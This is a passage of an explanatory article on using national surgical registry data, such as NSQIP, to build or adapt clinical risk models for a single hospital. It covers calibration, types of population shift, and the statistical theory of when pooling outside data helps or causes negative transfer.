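# Using national registry data to predict patient risk at a single hospital: when pooling helps and when it misleads

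## Why a hospital would borrow data, and what can go wrong

A clinical risk model is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, such as death within 30 days of an operation, from facts that clinicians already have: age, diagnoses, laboratory results, the planned procedure. Statisticians build one by fitting the formula to past patients with known outcomes. Surgeons use the estimates to explain risks before a patient consents, and hospitals use them to pick out patients who need closer watching. In the United States this is now routine. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, though the share was 86% among hospitals in a larger system and only 37% among independent ones. Many of the models come from outside. Four in five of the hospitals using them had models from the vendor of their electronic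 record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

A hospital that wants predictions for its own patients can use data from those patients, from other hospitals' patients, or from both. The *target hospital* is the one that wants the predictions. The *source data* is the large outside dataset, which may come from a group of other hospitals or from a *registry*, a database to which many hospitals send the same variables and outcomes, defined the same way.

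### Too few cases

Hospitals usually borrow data because they have too few cases of their own. Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2014), in *A study in transfer learning*, report that more than half of US hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. If 100 beds stay full all year and the average patient stays 4.8 days, the hospital admits about 7,600 patients (100 × 365 / 4.8). An outcome that affects 1% of patients would then give it at most about 76 cases a year.

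The older bed figure still holds. In 2023, 57% of US community hospitals had fewer than 100 staffed beds, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *Community Hospitals by Bed Size*, which draws on national statistics. Among rural community hospitals, the share that year was 85% (1,523 of 1,796), according to the American Hospital Association's *Rural Hospitals Are Already Struggling* (2025).

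Wiens and colleagues offered the assumption of full beds as an upper bound, and it is a generous one. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* lists 33.6 million admissions to 775,297 staffed beds in community hospitals, or about 43 admissions per bed per year. At that rate, a 100-bed hospital admits about 4,300 patients a year and sees 43 cases of a 1% outcome, while a 25-bed hospital sees about 11. Busy hospitals admit more patients per bed than this average. The smallest hospital that Wiens and colleagues studied, with about 180 beds, had 82 patients test positive for the gut infection *Clostridium difficile* among 11,380 admissions in one year.

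Forty-three cases are too few to reliably tell real risk factors from chance. Suppose 5% of patients have a characteristic that is unrelated to the outcome. About two of the 43 cases will have it. If three happen to have it, it looks roughly 40% more common among the cases than among patients generally, and if only one does, it looks protective. A model has to estimate the effect of every predictor at once, and Wiens and colleagues had 578 yes/no variables across their three hospitals. With so many variables and so few cases, a model overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training patients that will not recur in later ones. Large hospitals have the same problem with rarer outcomes. A 1,000-bed hospital sees about as few cases of an outcome that affects one patient in a thousand as a 100-bed hospital sees of one that affects one in a hundred.

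### What a registry holds and leaves out

The American College of Surgeons runs the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), a registry from which a hospital could borrow data. Its 2024 file holds 963,565 operations from 656 sites, with 317 variables for each operation, according to the College's *User Guide for the 2024 ACS NSQIP Participant Use Data File (PUF)* (2025). The yearly files since 2005 add up to about 13.6 million operations. The average site supplied fewer than 1,500 operations in 2024, so if 1% of its patients died, it would have about 15 deaths from which to estimate risk.

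At each site, a trained reviewer collects data from patients' charts, and some fields fill automatically from the hospital's systems. The variables known before surgery include age, sex, height and weight, smoking, diabetes, heart failure, dialysis, laboratory values, the code for the procedure, and the ASA class, a five-step grade of how ill the patient is. The reviewer then records deaths and complications within 30 days of the operation, including those after the patient has gone home. All sites use the same definitions, and the College audits a selection of sites. Auditors have disagreed with the recorded values about 2% of the time, and a site with more than 5% disagreement is excluded from the file.

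The data are clean, but they do not represent American surgery as a whole. Hospitals join voluntarily, some are outside the United States, and the file omits children, trauma cases and transplants. Most hospitals send only a sample of their operations, chosen on a rolling eight-day cycle so that each day of the week is equally likely to be sampled. Most may also send no more than three cases per cycle of certain common operations, such as hernia repairs and gallbladder removals. The file's *case mix*, meaning its make-up by age, illness, procedure and severity, therefore differs somewhat from that of the hospitals that supply it.

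The file's gaps matter more for prediction at one hospital. It has almost nothing on how a hospital works. It also omits preventive measures taken before surgery, and the College warns that this omission can make some conditions look less risky than they are. For example, heart failure will seem milder if most sites routinely treat it before they operate. Many laboratory values are missing, for 15% to over half of patients depending on the test. The file records nothing after day 30. Lorenzi, Sun and colleagues (2016) wanted to use NSQIP for their own university hospital. In *Transfer Learning via Latent Factor Modeling to Improve Prediction of Surgical Complications*, they listed the lack of variables on how care differs between health systems among its main gaps. They argued that a model of all the national data describes an aggregate of hospitals and loses accuracy for any one of them.

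The College also removes every site and region identifier to protect hospitals' privacy, so a participating hospital cannot find even its own patients in the file. Researchers using the file therefore have no direct way to measure how much risk varies between hospitals, which a hospital would want to know before borrowing data. A participating hospital that adds its own records to the file may also count some patients twice.

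Some of this may change. The American College of Surgeons' *Frequently Asked Questions about Clinical Data Strategy* describes a new digital registry that would take data directly from electronic records, cover all operations instead of a sample, and add medications and compliance with care protocols. The College planned a pilot for 2026 and wider adoption in early 2027.

Most clinicians encounter NSQIP through its public risk calculator. A surgeon enters the procedure code and 20 facts about the patient, but not the name of the hospital, and gets back a predicted length of stay and the chances of death, various complications, readmission and discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The American College of Surgeons built the calculator from more than 5.0 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020 (*About the ACS Risk Calculator*).

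### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

A risk model can be good in two separate ways. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks patients by risk. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

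Suppose a hospital has 300 surgical patients in three equal groups, and a model that doubles everybody's risk:

| Group | Patients | True risk | Deaths | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 2% | 2 | 4% | 4 |
| Middle | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| High | 100 | 30% | 30 | 60% | 60 |
| All | 300 | 14% | 42 | 28% | 84 |

The model ranks the groups correctly by risk. Its AUROC is 0.76, the same as that of a model with the true risks, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. (No model that uses only the group can reach 1, because most high-risk patients survive and a few low-risk patients die.) But every risk the model predicts is wrong by a factor of two. If the hospital sends every patient with a predicted risk above 15% to intensive care, it will send 200 patients, though only 100 have a true risk above 15%.

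The *O/E ratio* detects this error. It is the observed number of outcomes divided by the number expected from the model's predictions, here 42 / 84 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model predicted too many outcomes, and a ratio above 1 means it predicted too few. But a model can have a ratio of 1 and still be useless for telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. For example, a model that gave all 300 patients a risk of 14% would predict exactly 42 deaths, so its O/E ratio would be 1, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

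People also use the same ratio to grade hospitals, but they then trust the model and assume that a ratio above 1 suggests poor care. You can't tell from the ratio alone whether the care or the model is at fault. This matters less if you only want to tell a patient the risk of surgery at your hospital, since the patient faces the higher risk whatever the cause.

### How a hospital can differ from the source

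*Population shift* is any difference between source and target in the distribution of patients and outcomes. It helps to have the usual form of a risk model in view, logistic regression:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

For a risk p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The x's are the patient's characteristics, each b is the weight of one characteristic, and a sets the general level of risk. The x's, a, or the b's can differ at the target hospital.

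Under *covariate shift*, the hospital and the source differ only in the distribution of the x's. A hospital in a retirement town operates on more 80-year-olds than the registry average, but an 80-year-old with given illnesses runs the same risk there as anywhere else, so a source model with the right formula remains right. Predictions can go wrong if the source had few such patients or if the formula was only roughly right. For example, a straight line through age may fit the 60-year-olds who dominate the source but not the 85-year-olds. The NSQIP file puts everyone aged 90 or over in one category, so no model fitted to it can distinguish ages 91 and 99. Covariate shift can also change the AUROC even when the model is correct. A hospital that treated only the high-risk group in the table would find an AUROC of 0.5, even if every predicted risk were exactly right, because all its patients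 would have the same predicted risk.

*Baseline shift* is a change in only the intercept, a. For example, patients at the target hospital may die more often than patients of equal recorded severity elsewhere, perhaps because they arrive later in their illness or because there are fewer nurses at night. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, so true risks of 2%, 10% and 30% become about 4%, 18% and 46%. Every patient's risk rises, but their ranking stays the same. The mortality estimates that the College supplies with each NSQIP case are prone to this problem because of how they are calculated. The regression behind them allows for differences between hospitals, but the published probability includes only the patient's part and leaves out whatever the hospital itself adds to or subtracts from the risk.

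In *relationship shift* (also called concept shift), the b's change. For example, older patients in the source data may stay longer after a hip replacement, so age carries a large weight. If the target hospital sends everyone to a rehabilitation unit on the third day, age barely predicts length of stay there, and a model from the source will wrongly rank older patients as long-stayers. Adjusting the general level of the predictions cannot fix this, because the model ranks patients in the wrong order.

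Real hospitals may well show all three at once, to different degrees for different outcomes. Registry predictions of death within 30 days probably transfer better to a single hospital than predictions of discharge destination, which depends on what beds are available nearby.

### Five ways to use the data

A hospital can ignore the source data and train a *local-only model* on its own patients. It then avoids any shift except changes over time, and it can use every variable it records. Wiens and colleagues, for example, had variables for the attending doctor and the hospital unit, which have no meaning at another hospital. The drawback is that the model has few cases to learn from.

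*Porting* is the other extreme, in which the hospital uses a source-trained model unchanged. This needs no local outcomes, but the model can use only the *shared variables*, those that both source and target record. The restriction can exclude many variables even when the hospitals are closely related. Of the 578 variables at the three hospitals that Wiens and colleagues studied, all in one health system, only 256 were common to all three. Entering a patient's details into the NSQIP calculator is also porting. The American College of Surgeons does not allow other software to embed or automate the calculator. Its *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* describes the only built-in correction, a button with which the surgeon can raise a patient's predicted risks by one or two standard deviations but not lower them.

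*Recalibration* keeps the ported model's ranking of patients but corrects its predicted risks. The simplest version adds a constant to everyone's log-odds, which corrects baseline shift. A second version also multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which corrects the spread of the risks as well as their level. For the model in the table, multiplying the log-odds by 0.85 and then subtracting 1.19 changes predictions of 4%, 20% and 60% to about 2%, 9% and 30%. Recalibration estimates only one or two numbers, so a modest number of local outcomes can help a lot.

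With *pooling*, the hospital trains one model on source and target patients together. Lorenzi and colleagues had 13,493 patients of their own and 971,455 from NSQIP, so a simple pool would have been under 1.4% local. Unless the hospital gives the local patients extra weight, the pooled model will be nearly the same as the national model, and where the b's differ, its values will be close to the national ones.

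*Adaptation* starts from a source model and adjusts its coefficients or weights to fit the target data. One form is fine-tuning, in which a neural network trained on the source is trained further on local patients. Coefficients stay near their source values unless the local data clearly contradict them. Adaptation is the only borrowing method designed to deal with relationship shift directly, but it needs local cases to do so, and somebody has to decide how freely the coefficients may move.

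Borrowing source data can also give worse predictions than the local-only model would have given, which is called *negative transfer*. Whether it has happened can depend on the measure. Suppose the hospital in the 300-patient example has so little data that its local-only model gives everyone the average risk of 14%. The ported model, with its doubled risks, ranks patients far better (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.5). But the average squared gap between its predicted risks and the true risks is 0.033, against 0.014 for the flat 14%. Borrowing therefore improved the ranking but made the risk that a surgeon would read out to a patient less accurate. After the recalibration above, the ported model's gap falls below 0.0001, and it does better than the local-only model on both measures.

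## What theory says about pooling: less variance, more bias

Borrowing records from other hospitals adds patients, which reduces the error that comes from chance (the variance). But those patients' risks may differ from those of the hospital's own patients, which would add systematic error (the bias). This trade-off appears even in a model that gives every patient the same risk.

### One event rate

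Suppose 6% of a hospital's patients die after some operation, but the hospital does not know this. It has records of 300 patients, and the death rate is 4% in a registry of 100,000 patients.

The hospital can estimate its rate as the share of its own 300 patients who died. This is right on average, but chance moves it up or down, with a variance v:

v = rate × (1 − rate) / n = 0.06 × 0.94 / 300 = 0.000188

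The typical error is the square root of v, 1.37 percentage points, so an observed rate of 4.6% or 7.4% would be unremarkable. The registry rate has a chance error of only 0.06 points, but it differs from the hospital's rate by b, 2.0 points, and even ten million patients would not reduce that gap.

The hospital can also blend the two, with weight w on its own rate and 1 − w on the registry's. If we ignore the registry's tiny chance error, the blend has

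mean squared error = w²v + (1 − w)²b²

The blend's expected squared error is lowest when w = b² / (b² + v), which here is 0.0004 / 0.000588, or 0.68. At that weight, the blend's typical error is 1.13 points, lower than that of either estimate alone.

Naive pooling is also a blend, but it counts every patient equally, so the number of patients sets the weights. Local patients get a weight of 300 / 100,300, or 0.3%, and the typical error is 2.0 points, about the same as using the registry alone. The best weight requires counting each registry patient as about 0.0014 of a local one, so that all 100,000 together count as 141 local patients.

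The same number marks the break-even point. Local data alone beat the registry rate once v is smaller than b², which happens when the hospital has more than

rate × (1 − rate) / b² = 0.0564 / 0.0004 = 141 patients

The best blend of registry data with 300 local patients is exactly as accurate as 441 local patients alone, so the registry adds as much information as 141 local patients would. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) derived the general result in *Data enriched linear regression*. A source dataset of any size adds at most as much information as σ²/δ² local observations, where σ² is the variance of one outcome and δ is the gap. Because the gap is squared, this limit falls quickly as the gap grows. The registry is equivalent to 2,256 local patients when the gap is half a point, but only 35 when it is four points.

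| Local patients | Local only | Registry only | Best blend | Best weight on local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.36 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| 141 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 3,000 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

Typical errors are in percentage points and assume a true rate of 6% and a registry rate of 4%. The gain from pooling is equivalent to adding a fixed number of patients, so it matters to a hospital with 50 cases and hardly at all to one with 3,000. This is why Chen and colleagues call the benefit a small-sample phenomenon.

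The best blend of two datasets always has at least half the squared error of the better dataset alone, so a hospital that simply picked the better one would never be very far from the best it could do. Much of the theory reduces the problem to that choice. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) covers a small randomised trial, which is unbiased, and a large set of ordinary records, which may be biased. According to the summary of this result in *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026), the right policy is to use the small sample alone if the bias is larger than roughly σ/√n, the chance error of the small sample, and to pool as though there were no bias if it is smaller. In the example, the chance error is 1.37 points and the gap is 2.0, so the hospital should ignore the registry.

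Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) object in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that results of this type hide constant factors that matter in practice. The objection seems fair here, because the difference between 1.37 and 1.13 is one of those constants, and the hospital would need 141 more patients to make up that difference without the registry.

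### The gap is as hard to measure as the rate

The best weight depends on b, which the hospital can only estimate by subtracting the registry rate from its own observed rate. Oberst and colleagues point out that when the two rates are estimated independently, this difference is at least as uncertain as the local rate, because its variance is the local variance plus the registry's. A hospital with too few patients to estimate its death rate precisely therefore also has too few to estimate b precisely.

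In the example, the hospital expects 18 deaths, but chance could easily produce four more or four fewer. With 14 deaths, the observed rate is 4.7%, close to the registry's, so the formula gives local data only 23% of the weight. The blended estimate is 4.2%, which is further from the true 6% than the local rate alone. With 22 deaths, the observed rate is 7.3%, the gap from the registry is larger, and local data get 83% of the weight, giving a blended estimate of 6.8%. The formula therefore gives the registry the most weight when chance has already moved the hospital's own rate towards the registry's.

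The next table shows how much this reduces accuracy on average for a hospital with 300 patients and a true rate of 6%. The calculation treats the observed local rate as normally distributed.

| True gap | Local only | Registry only | Blend, gap known | Blend, gap estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1 point | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 2 points | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
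| 4 points | 1.37 | 4.00 | 1.30 | 1.53 |

Blending helps when the gap between the hospital and the registry is smaller than 2 points. At 2 points, having to estimate the gap cancels the whole benefit, and at 4 points blending does harm. The harm fades at very large gaps because they are obvious even in a small sample.

Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated several published ways of combining a biased and an unbiased estimate. In one setting, with 1,000 observations behind each estimate, their own method was more accurate than the unbiased estimate until the bias reached about 2/√n. Most of the methods did worst when the bias was between 3/√n and 5/√n, which is large enough to add error but still hard to detect. No method for estimating a single quantity can avoid this tradeoff, because none is more accurate than the plain local average at every possible bias.

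A hospital might instead test whether its rate differs significantly from the registry's and pool if it doesn't. With 300 patients, the usual test would miss a two-point gap more than half the time. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) evaluates this approach using two estimates of how newspapers affect voter turnout, one unbiased and the other more precise but possibly biased. When the bias was close to the size at which the test starts to reject, using the test to choose between the estimates gave a mean squared error 75% higher than always using the unbiased one, and 118% higher than that of an oracle, a hypothetical analyst who knows how large the bias is. The paper's smooth blend of the two estimates never went more than 44% above the oracle, which is the best that any method can guarantee in this example. The blend's mean squared error was about 40% lower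 than the unbiased estimate's when there was no bias, and 29% to 39% higher when the bias was large.

Registry data can improve a hospital's best guess, but it cannot validly narrow the margin of error much without outside knowledge about the bias. According to *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability*, no confidence interval that stays valid whatever the bias can be shorter than the small-sample interval by more than a constant factor, unless the bias is known beforehand to be small. The spread of rates among registry hospitals would provide that knowledge. If few hospitals differed from the average by more than a point, a two-point gap would be unlikely even before looking at the hospital's own data. But users of the NSQIP file cannot see that spread.

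### From one rate to a regression

In a regression model, each coefficient that the hospital estimates from its own patients adds chance error, and so does the intercept. In ordinary least-squares regression, chance contributes

d × σ² / n

to the average squared error of the predictions, where d is the number of coefficients, counting the intercept. With 300 patients and σ² = 0.0564 as before, estimating the intercept alone gives a typical error of 1.37 points. Estimating an intercept and 20 predictor coefficients gives 6.3 points, which is more than the average risk of 6%. (Deaths call for logistic regression, where the arithmetic is only approximate, but the growth with d is similar.)

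The break-even size grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. If the registry model's predictions are typically off by two percentage points at this hospital, a local model with 21 coefficients needs about 21 × 141 = 2,961 patients, or roughly 178 deaths, to do as well. Resetting only the registry model's intercept takes far fewer patients. If the hospital differs from the registry only in its general level of risk, the other 20 coefficients are already right, and refitting them adds chance error without reducing bias.

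Most hospitals probably fall between these cases. Data-enriched regression, the method of Chen and colleagues, lets the coefficients differ but charges for each difference. The work came out of a problem at Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a larger panel of volunteers. In a hospital's terms, the method gives local patients the coefficients β and source patients the coefficients β + γ, so γ holds the differences. It then chooses both to minimise

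Σ over local patients (Y − Xβ)² + Σ over source patients (Y − X(β + γ))² + λ × (size of γ)

Here Y is a patient's outcome, X is the list of the patient's characteristics, and λ is a penalty that the analyst sets. Setting λ = 0 gives the two groups separate models, while an infinite λ forces the differences to zero, which is pooling. For a single rate, the registry as a whole counts as about λ local patients, and the best value in the example is 141. An analyst can also exempt the intercept from the penalty, so that the hospital keeps its own baseline while its other coefficients stay near the registry's.

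Chen and colleagues proved that if the model has at least five coefficients, and the small sample has at least ten more observations than coefficients, then using the small sample alone is *inadmissible*, meaning that some blend of the two samples has lower expected error whatever the bias. This result has no counterpart for a single rate. Roughly speaking, several coefficients give several measurements of how much the two populations differ, so a method can estimate the overall gap better than it can from one. In simulations with 1,000 local and 10,000 source observations, ten coefficients and no real difference between the groups, the local-only regression had 3.18 times the error of an oracle using the best λ, pooling had 1.01 times, and data-enriched regression with λ chosen from the data had 1.15 times.

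This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The blend's advantage shrinks to almost nothing when the bias is large, while the error of naive pooling grows without limit as the bias increases. The proof also assumes normally distributed outcomes, whereas death is a binary outcome. Finally, the guarantee covers the total error across all coefficients but not the error in each one, a limitation that Oberst and colleagues note for shrinkage methods in general. The estimated effect of dialysis, for example, could become less accurate even as the total error falls.

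Pooling can instead reduce bias and increase variance when a hospital has more predictors than patients, as it would with 300 operations and the 317 variables in the NSQIP file. Many sets of coefficients then fit the training patients perfectly, and theorists often study the smallest such set. That choice pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the local-only model is already biased. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) analyses one way to use source data in this setting, which reduces the bias but always increases the variance. When the predictors are uncorrelated, negative transfer occurs once the difference between the source and target coefficients is as large as the target coefficients themselves.

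### What each kind of shift does to a pooled model

**Covariate shift** does no lasting harm if the model has the right form, because registry and local patients then have the same coefficients, however different their average age. Logistic regression is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that doing this on the source data alone (here, the registry) is optimal in the worst case under these conditions, up to constant factors.

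If the form is wrong, the best coefficients depend on who is in the data. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) locates the serious problem in this case, and so do Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. Suppose true risk rises slowly with age and then quickly, and the model has only a straight line:

| Age | True risk | Line fitted to registry | Share of registry | Share of hospital |
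|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60s | 2% | 1.4% | 45% | 10% |
| 70s | 4% | 5.3% | 45% | 30% |
| 80s | 12% | 9.2% | 10% | 60% |

Across the registry, the line predicts an average risk of 3.9%, which matches the true average. At a hospital in a retirement town, it predicts 7.2%, but the true average is 8.6%, so the O/E ratio is 1.19. The hospital might well conclude that its care was poor, even though a patient of any given age runs the same risk there as elsewhere. Adding more registry patients would make the estimate of the line more precise but would not remove this error.

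Analysts can fix this before any hospital uses the model, because a registry has enough patients to fit a more flexible formula. In the example, one coefficient per age group would remove the error. If the formula has to stay simple, they can give more weight to registry patients who resemble the target hospital's (importance weighting), though this increases variance.

**Baseline shift** changes calibration but not the ranking of patients. If a hospital's patients have double the odds, the risks for the three groups in the earlier example rise from 2%, 10% and 30% to 4%, 18% and 46%. A model that pools 100,000 registry patients with a few hundred local ones will still predict almost exactly the registry risks for this hospital's patients. With equal numbers in each group, the O/E ratio is 68 / 42, or about 1.6. Adding a yes/no variable that marks local patients corrects this within a pooled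 model by giving the hospital its own intercept, and requires only one extra coefficient.

**Relationship shift** causes an error that more registry data cannot remove. Suppose that in the registry 2% of planned operations and 10% of emergency operations lead to a complication. At a cancer centre both rates are 6%, because its planned operations are harder than their procedure codes suggest and its emergency patients are mostly people the staff already know. Half of its operations are planned and half are emergencies. The registry model predicts the right average, so its O/E ratio is 1 and adjusting the intercept does not help, but each prediction is wrong by 4 points. The centre would do better to ignore the distinction and use its own overall rate, which has a typical error of 1.37 points when estimated from 300 patients.

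*When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) works out exactly how pooling lowers variance and raises bias in ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps coefficients small. Part of the error on target patients comes from noise in the outcomes, and it falls as source patients join the pool. The rest depends on the difference between the source's true coefficients and the target's, multiplied by the source's share of the information in the pool. As the source grows, that share approaches one, and the error settles at the full difference between the predictions from the two sets of coefficients.

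A registry also mixes many hospitals, some of which may resemble the target much more than others. If the analyst knew which hospitals were similar enough, pooling only those would reduce variance with little bias. *Sufficiency-principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (2025) treats not knowing this as a core difficulty of pooling. This matters in practice because each added hospital can widen the mismatch between the training data and the target, as Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) show in *The Data Addition Dilemma*.

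### The cost of keeping only shared variables

Restricting a model to the shared variables costs accuracy even if the two populations are identical.

Suppose a hospital records a frailty score that the registry lacks. A quarter of its patients are frail and have a 15% risk of death, and the rest have a 3% risk, so the average is 6%. The best model without the score predicts 6% for everybody. It is perfectly calibrated overall, with an O/E ratio of 1, but its predictions are typically off by 5.2 points, however large the registry is. A local-only model that estimates the two rates from 75 frail and 225 other patients is typically off by 2.3 points. The hospital's own 300 records give better predictions here because they include the frailty score, though with a weaker variable the registry model could easily do better. In general, a model limited to the shared variables misses the variation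 in true risk among patients who look the same on those variables.

Missing variables can also create a shift where none existed. Suppose that only one patient in twelve in the registry is frail, and that the risk of death is 15% for frail patients and 3% for others, both in the registry and at the hospital. If the frailty score is recorded, this is pure covariate shift, which is harmless. Without the score, an analyst sees only that the death rate is 4% in the registry and 6% at the hospital. The gap at the start of this section could have arisen this way, with no difference in care.

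In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) list unrecorded prognostic factors, such as tumour genetics, and differing standards of care as causes of relationship shift. They studied patients at six academic hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. When they trained models at one hospital and tested them at another, calibration tended to be worse the more the two hospitals' patients and outcomes diverged. The rank correlation between divergence and calibration error was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Their measure of divergence combined patient characteristics with outcomes, so it cannot separate the kinds of shift.

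A hospital that borrows registry data must therefore weigh the reduction in variance from having more patients against the information lost by using fewer variables. That loss does not depend on the size of the registry. The hospital can estimate it by fitting two models to its own records, one with all its variables and one with only the shared ones, though with few cases this comparison will be noisy too.

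### A general bound, and its limits

The calculations so far assume a particular model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made almost no assumptions about how source and target are related, and bounded the error that a model trained on both can make at the target. Their simplest result bounds the target error by the sum of three things: the error at the source, the difference between the two distributions of patients, and the difference in how characteristics relate to outcomes. The full version covers a model trained on a weighted mix:

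ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + V + 2(1 − α) × A

Here V is a variance term and A is the total mismatch between source and target:

V = 4 √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) × √(K / m), where K = 2d log(2(m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)

A = D/2 + 4 √((2d log(2m′) + log(8/δ)) / m′) + λ

The symbols mean the following:

- h is a rule that labels each patient yes or no, for example "will die" or "will survive". The analyst chooses it from a fixed set, such as all linear rules on the available predictors.
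- ε_T(h) is the share of target patients that h labels wrongly, and ε_S(h) is the same share for source patients.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on target errors during training. The trained rule ĥ minimises α times the error rate on the target training patients plus (1 − α) times the error rate on the source ones.
- h\* is the rule in the set with the lowest true error at the target.
- m is the total number of training patients with known outcomes, and β is the share of them from the target.
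- d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is. For linear rules it is the number of predictors plus one.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails, which the analyst sets.
- D is the divergence between the two groups of patients. For any two rules in the set, compare how often they disagree on source patients and on target patients. D is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules gives, estimated from m′ patients on each side, whose outcomes need not be known.
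- λ is the lowest total of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single rule achieves.

The variance term V shrinks as m grows, but the bias term, 2(1 − α) × A, stays the same. If α = 1, the bias term disappears and the bound is the ordinary one for local data alone. Ben-David and colleagues showed that once the target has more than about d/A² patients, the bound is smallest at α = 1, which means using only local data even if the source is infinite. This cut-off has the same form as the break-even size for a single rate, with a measure of how hard the model is to estimate divided by the square of the mismatch. In their illustration, d is 1,601 and A is 0.715, which gives a cut-off of about 3,130.

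A hospital cannot use the formula to decide whether to borrow registry data, because the formula gives only a very loose upper bound on error. With 300 local patients, 100,000 registry patients, 20 predictors and δ = 0.05, the variance term for local data alone is 5.3, though no error rate can exceed 1. With all the weight on the registry, it is 0.29, while a rule that predicts survival for everybody is wrong for only 6% of patients.

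The mismatch is also hard to measure. Computing D exactly is intractable for linear rules, so Ben-David and colleagues approximated it using the error of a classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases. This gives a value below D, but the bound requires one above it. Estimating λ takes outcomes from the target hospital, and a hospital with enough of those would have little need for outside data. Even if two hospitals were identical, λ would not be zero, because no rule predicts deaths perfectly. Finally, the bound applies to yes/no labels. A model that doubled every patient's predicted risk could give most patients the same labels as a correct model, so a low bound is not evidence of good calibration.

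The formula seems to get the shape of the trade-off right. Ben-David and colleagues tested it on Amazon product reviews, using reviews of other products to help tell positive reviews of clothing from negative ones. They dropped λ as negligible, because reviewers praise different products in much the same words. The real error rose and fell with α much as the bound did, and the α that minimised the bound gave low error in every comparison. Hospitals have less reason to assume that λ is negligible, because relationship shift makes it large.

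### What local outcomes are worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replaced the divergence with a measure that follows more closely what a learner needs. Call a rule's *excess error* the amount by which it does worse than the best rule in the set. Their *transfer exponent* ρ is the smallest number for which

(excess error at the target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error at the source)

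holds for every rule, with C a constant. If ρ is 1, a rule that is nearly the best at the source is nearly the best at the target. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a rule within one percentage point of the best at the source could be ten points from the best at the target, since 0.1² = 0.01.

When outcomes are equally noisy in the registry and at the hospital, n registry patients are worth about n^(1/ρ) local ones, which *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes as the effective data size of the source. Constants aside, 100,000 registry patients count as 100,000 local ones if ρ is 1, 316 if ρ is 2, and 46 if ρ is 3. A registry can thus be worth very little even if the same rule is best for both populations. For example, if the best rule is a cut-off on one laboratory value and the registry has few patients near it, the registry does little to locate the cut-off, however many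 patients it has elsewhere. The relation is not symmetric, because data from a hospital with many patients near the cut-off might work well for the registry's population.

Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that the best achievable error is, up to constants, what the more informative of the two datasets gives by itself. This is the same pick-one result as for a single rate, in a much more general setting, and again the analyst doesn't know which dataset is better. Comparing the two models on held-out local patients can add an error of order 1/√n, which is larger than the difference the comparison is meant to detect. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead find all the rules whose error on local patients is not clearly worse than that of the best local rule, then choose the one with the fewest errors on the source. This nearly matches the better dataset without any estimate of ρ. They describe their procedures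 as theoretical.

If the best source rule is not the best target rule, ρ is infinite. For this case, Hanneke and Kpotufe have a second result, which guarantees an error of roughly the local-only error or the source error plus a floor, whichever is smaller. The floor is the excess error of the best source rule at the target. It again reflects relationship shift, and only local outcomes can bring the error below it.

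More recently, Cherkaoui and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding which source data to pool. They define the *transfer gain* as the local-only model's error on target patients minus the pooled model's error on the same patients, so a negative gain is negative transfer. The exact gain depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown, so they use estimates and correct for the added noise. Their procedure considers small batches of records from several sources and adds a batch only if its estimated gain passes a test. Under their assumptions, the accepted batches improve predictions with high probability, and the method avoided negative transfer in their experiments on synthetic and real data. However, the assumptions include a linear model, and the estimated gain still relies on coefficients from the small local sample.

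*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists two gaps in the theory that matter for hospitals. The field needs methods that remain reliable when some sources are badly mismatched, and it needs theory for modern machine-learning models, since most existing results cover linear models and their close relatives.

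## Ways to adapt a registry model, and simulations that compare them

A hospital adapting a registry model must decide how much of it to re-estimate from its own patients, which involves the same trade-off between bias and variance. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they re-estimate, from least to most.

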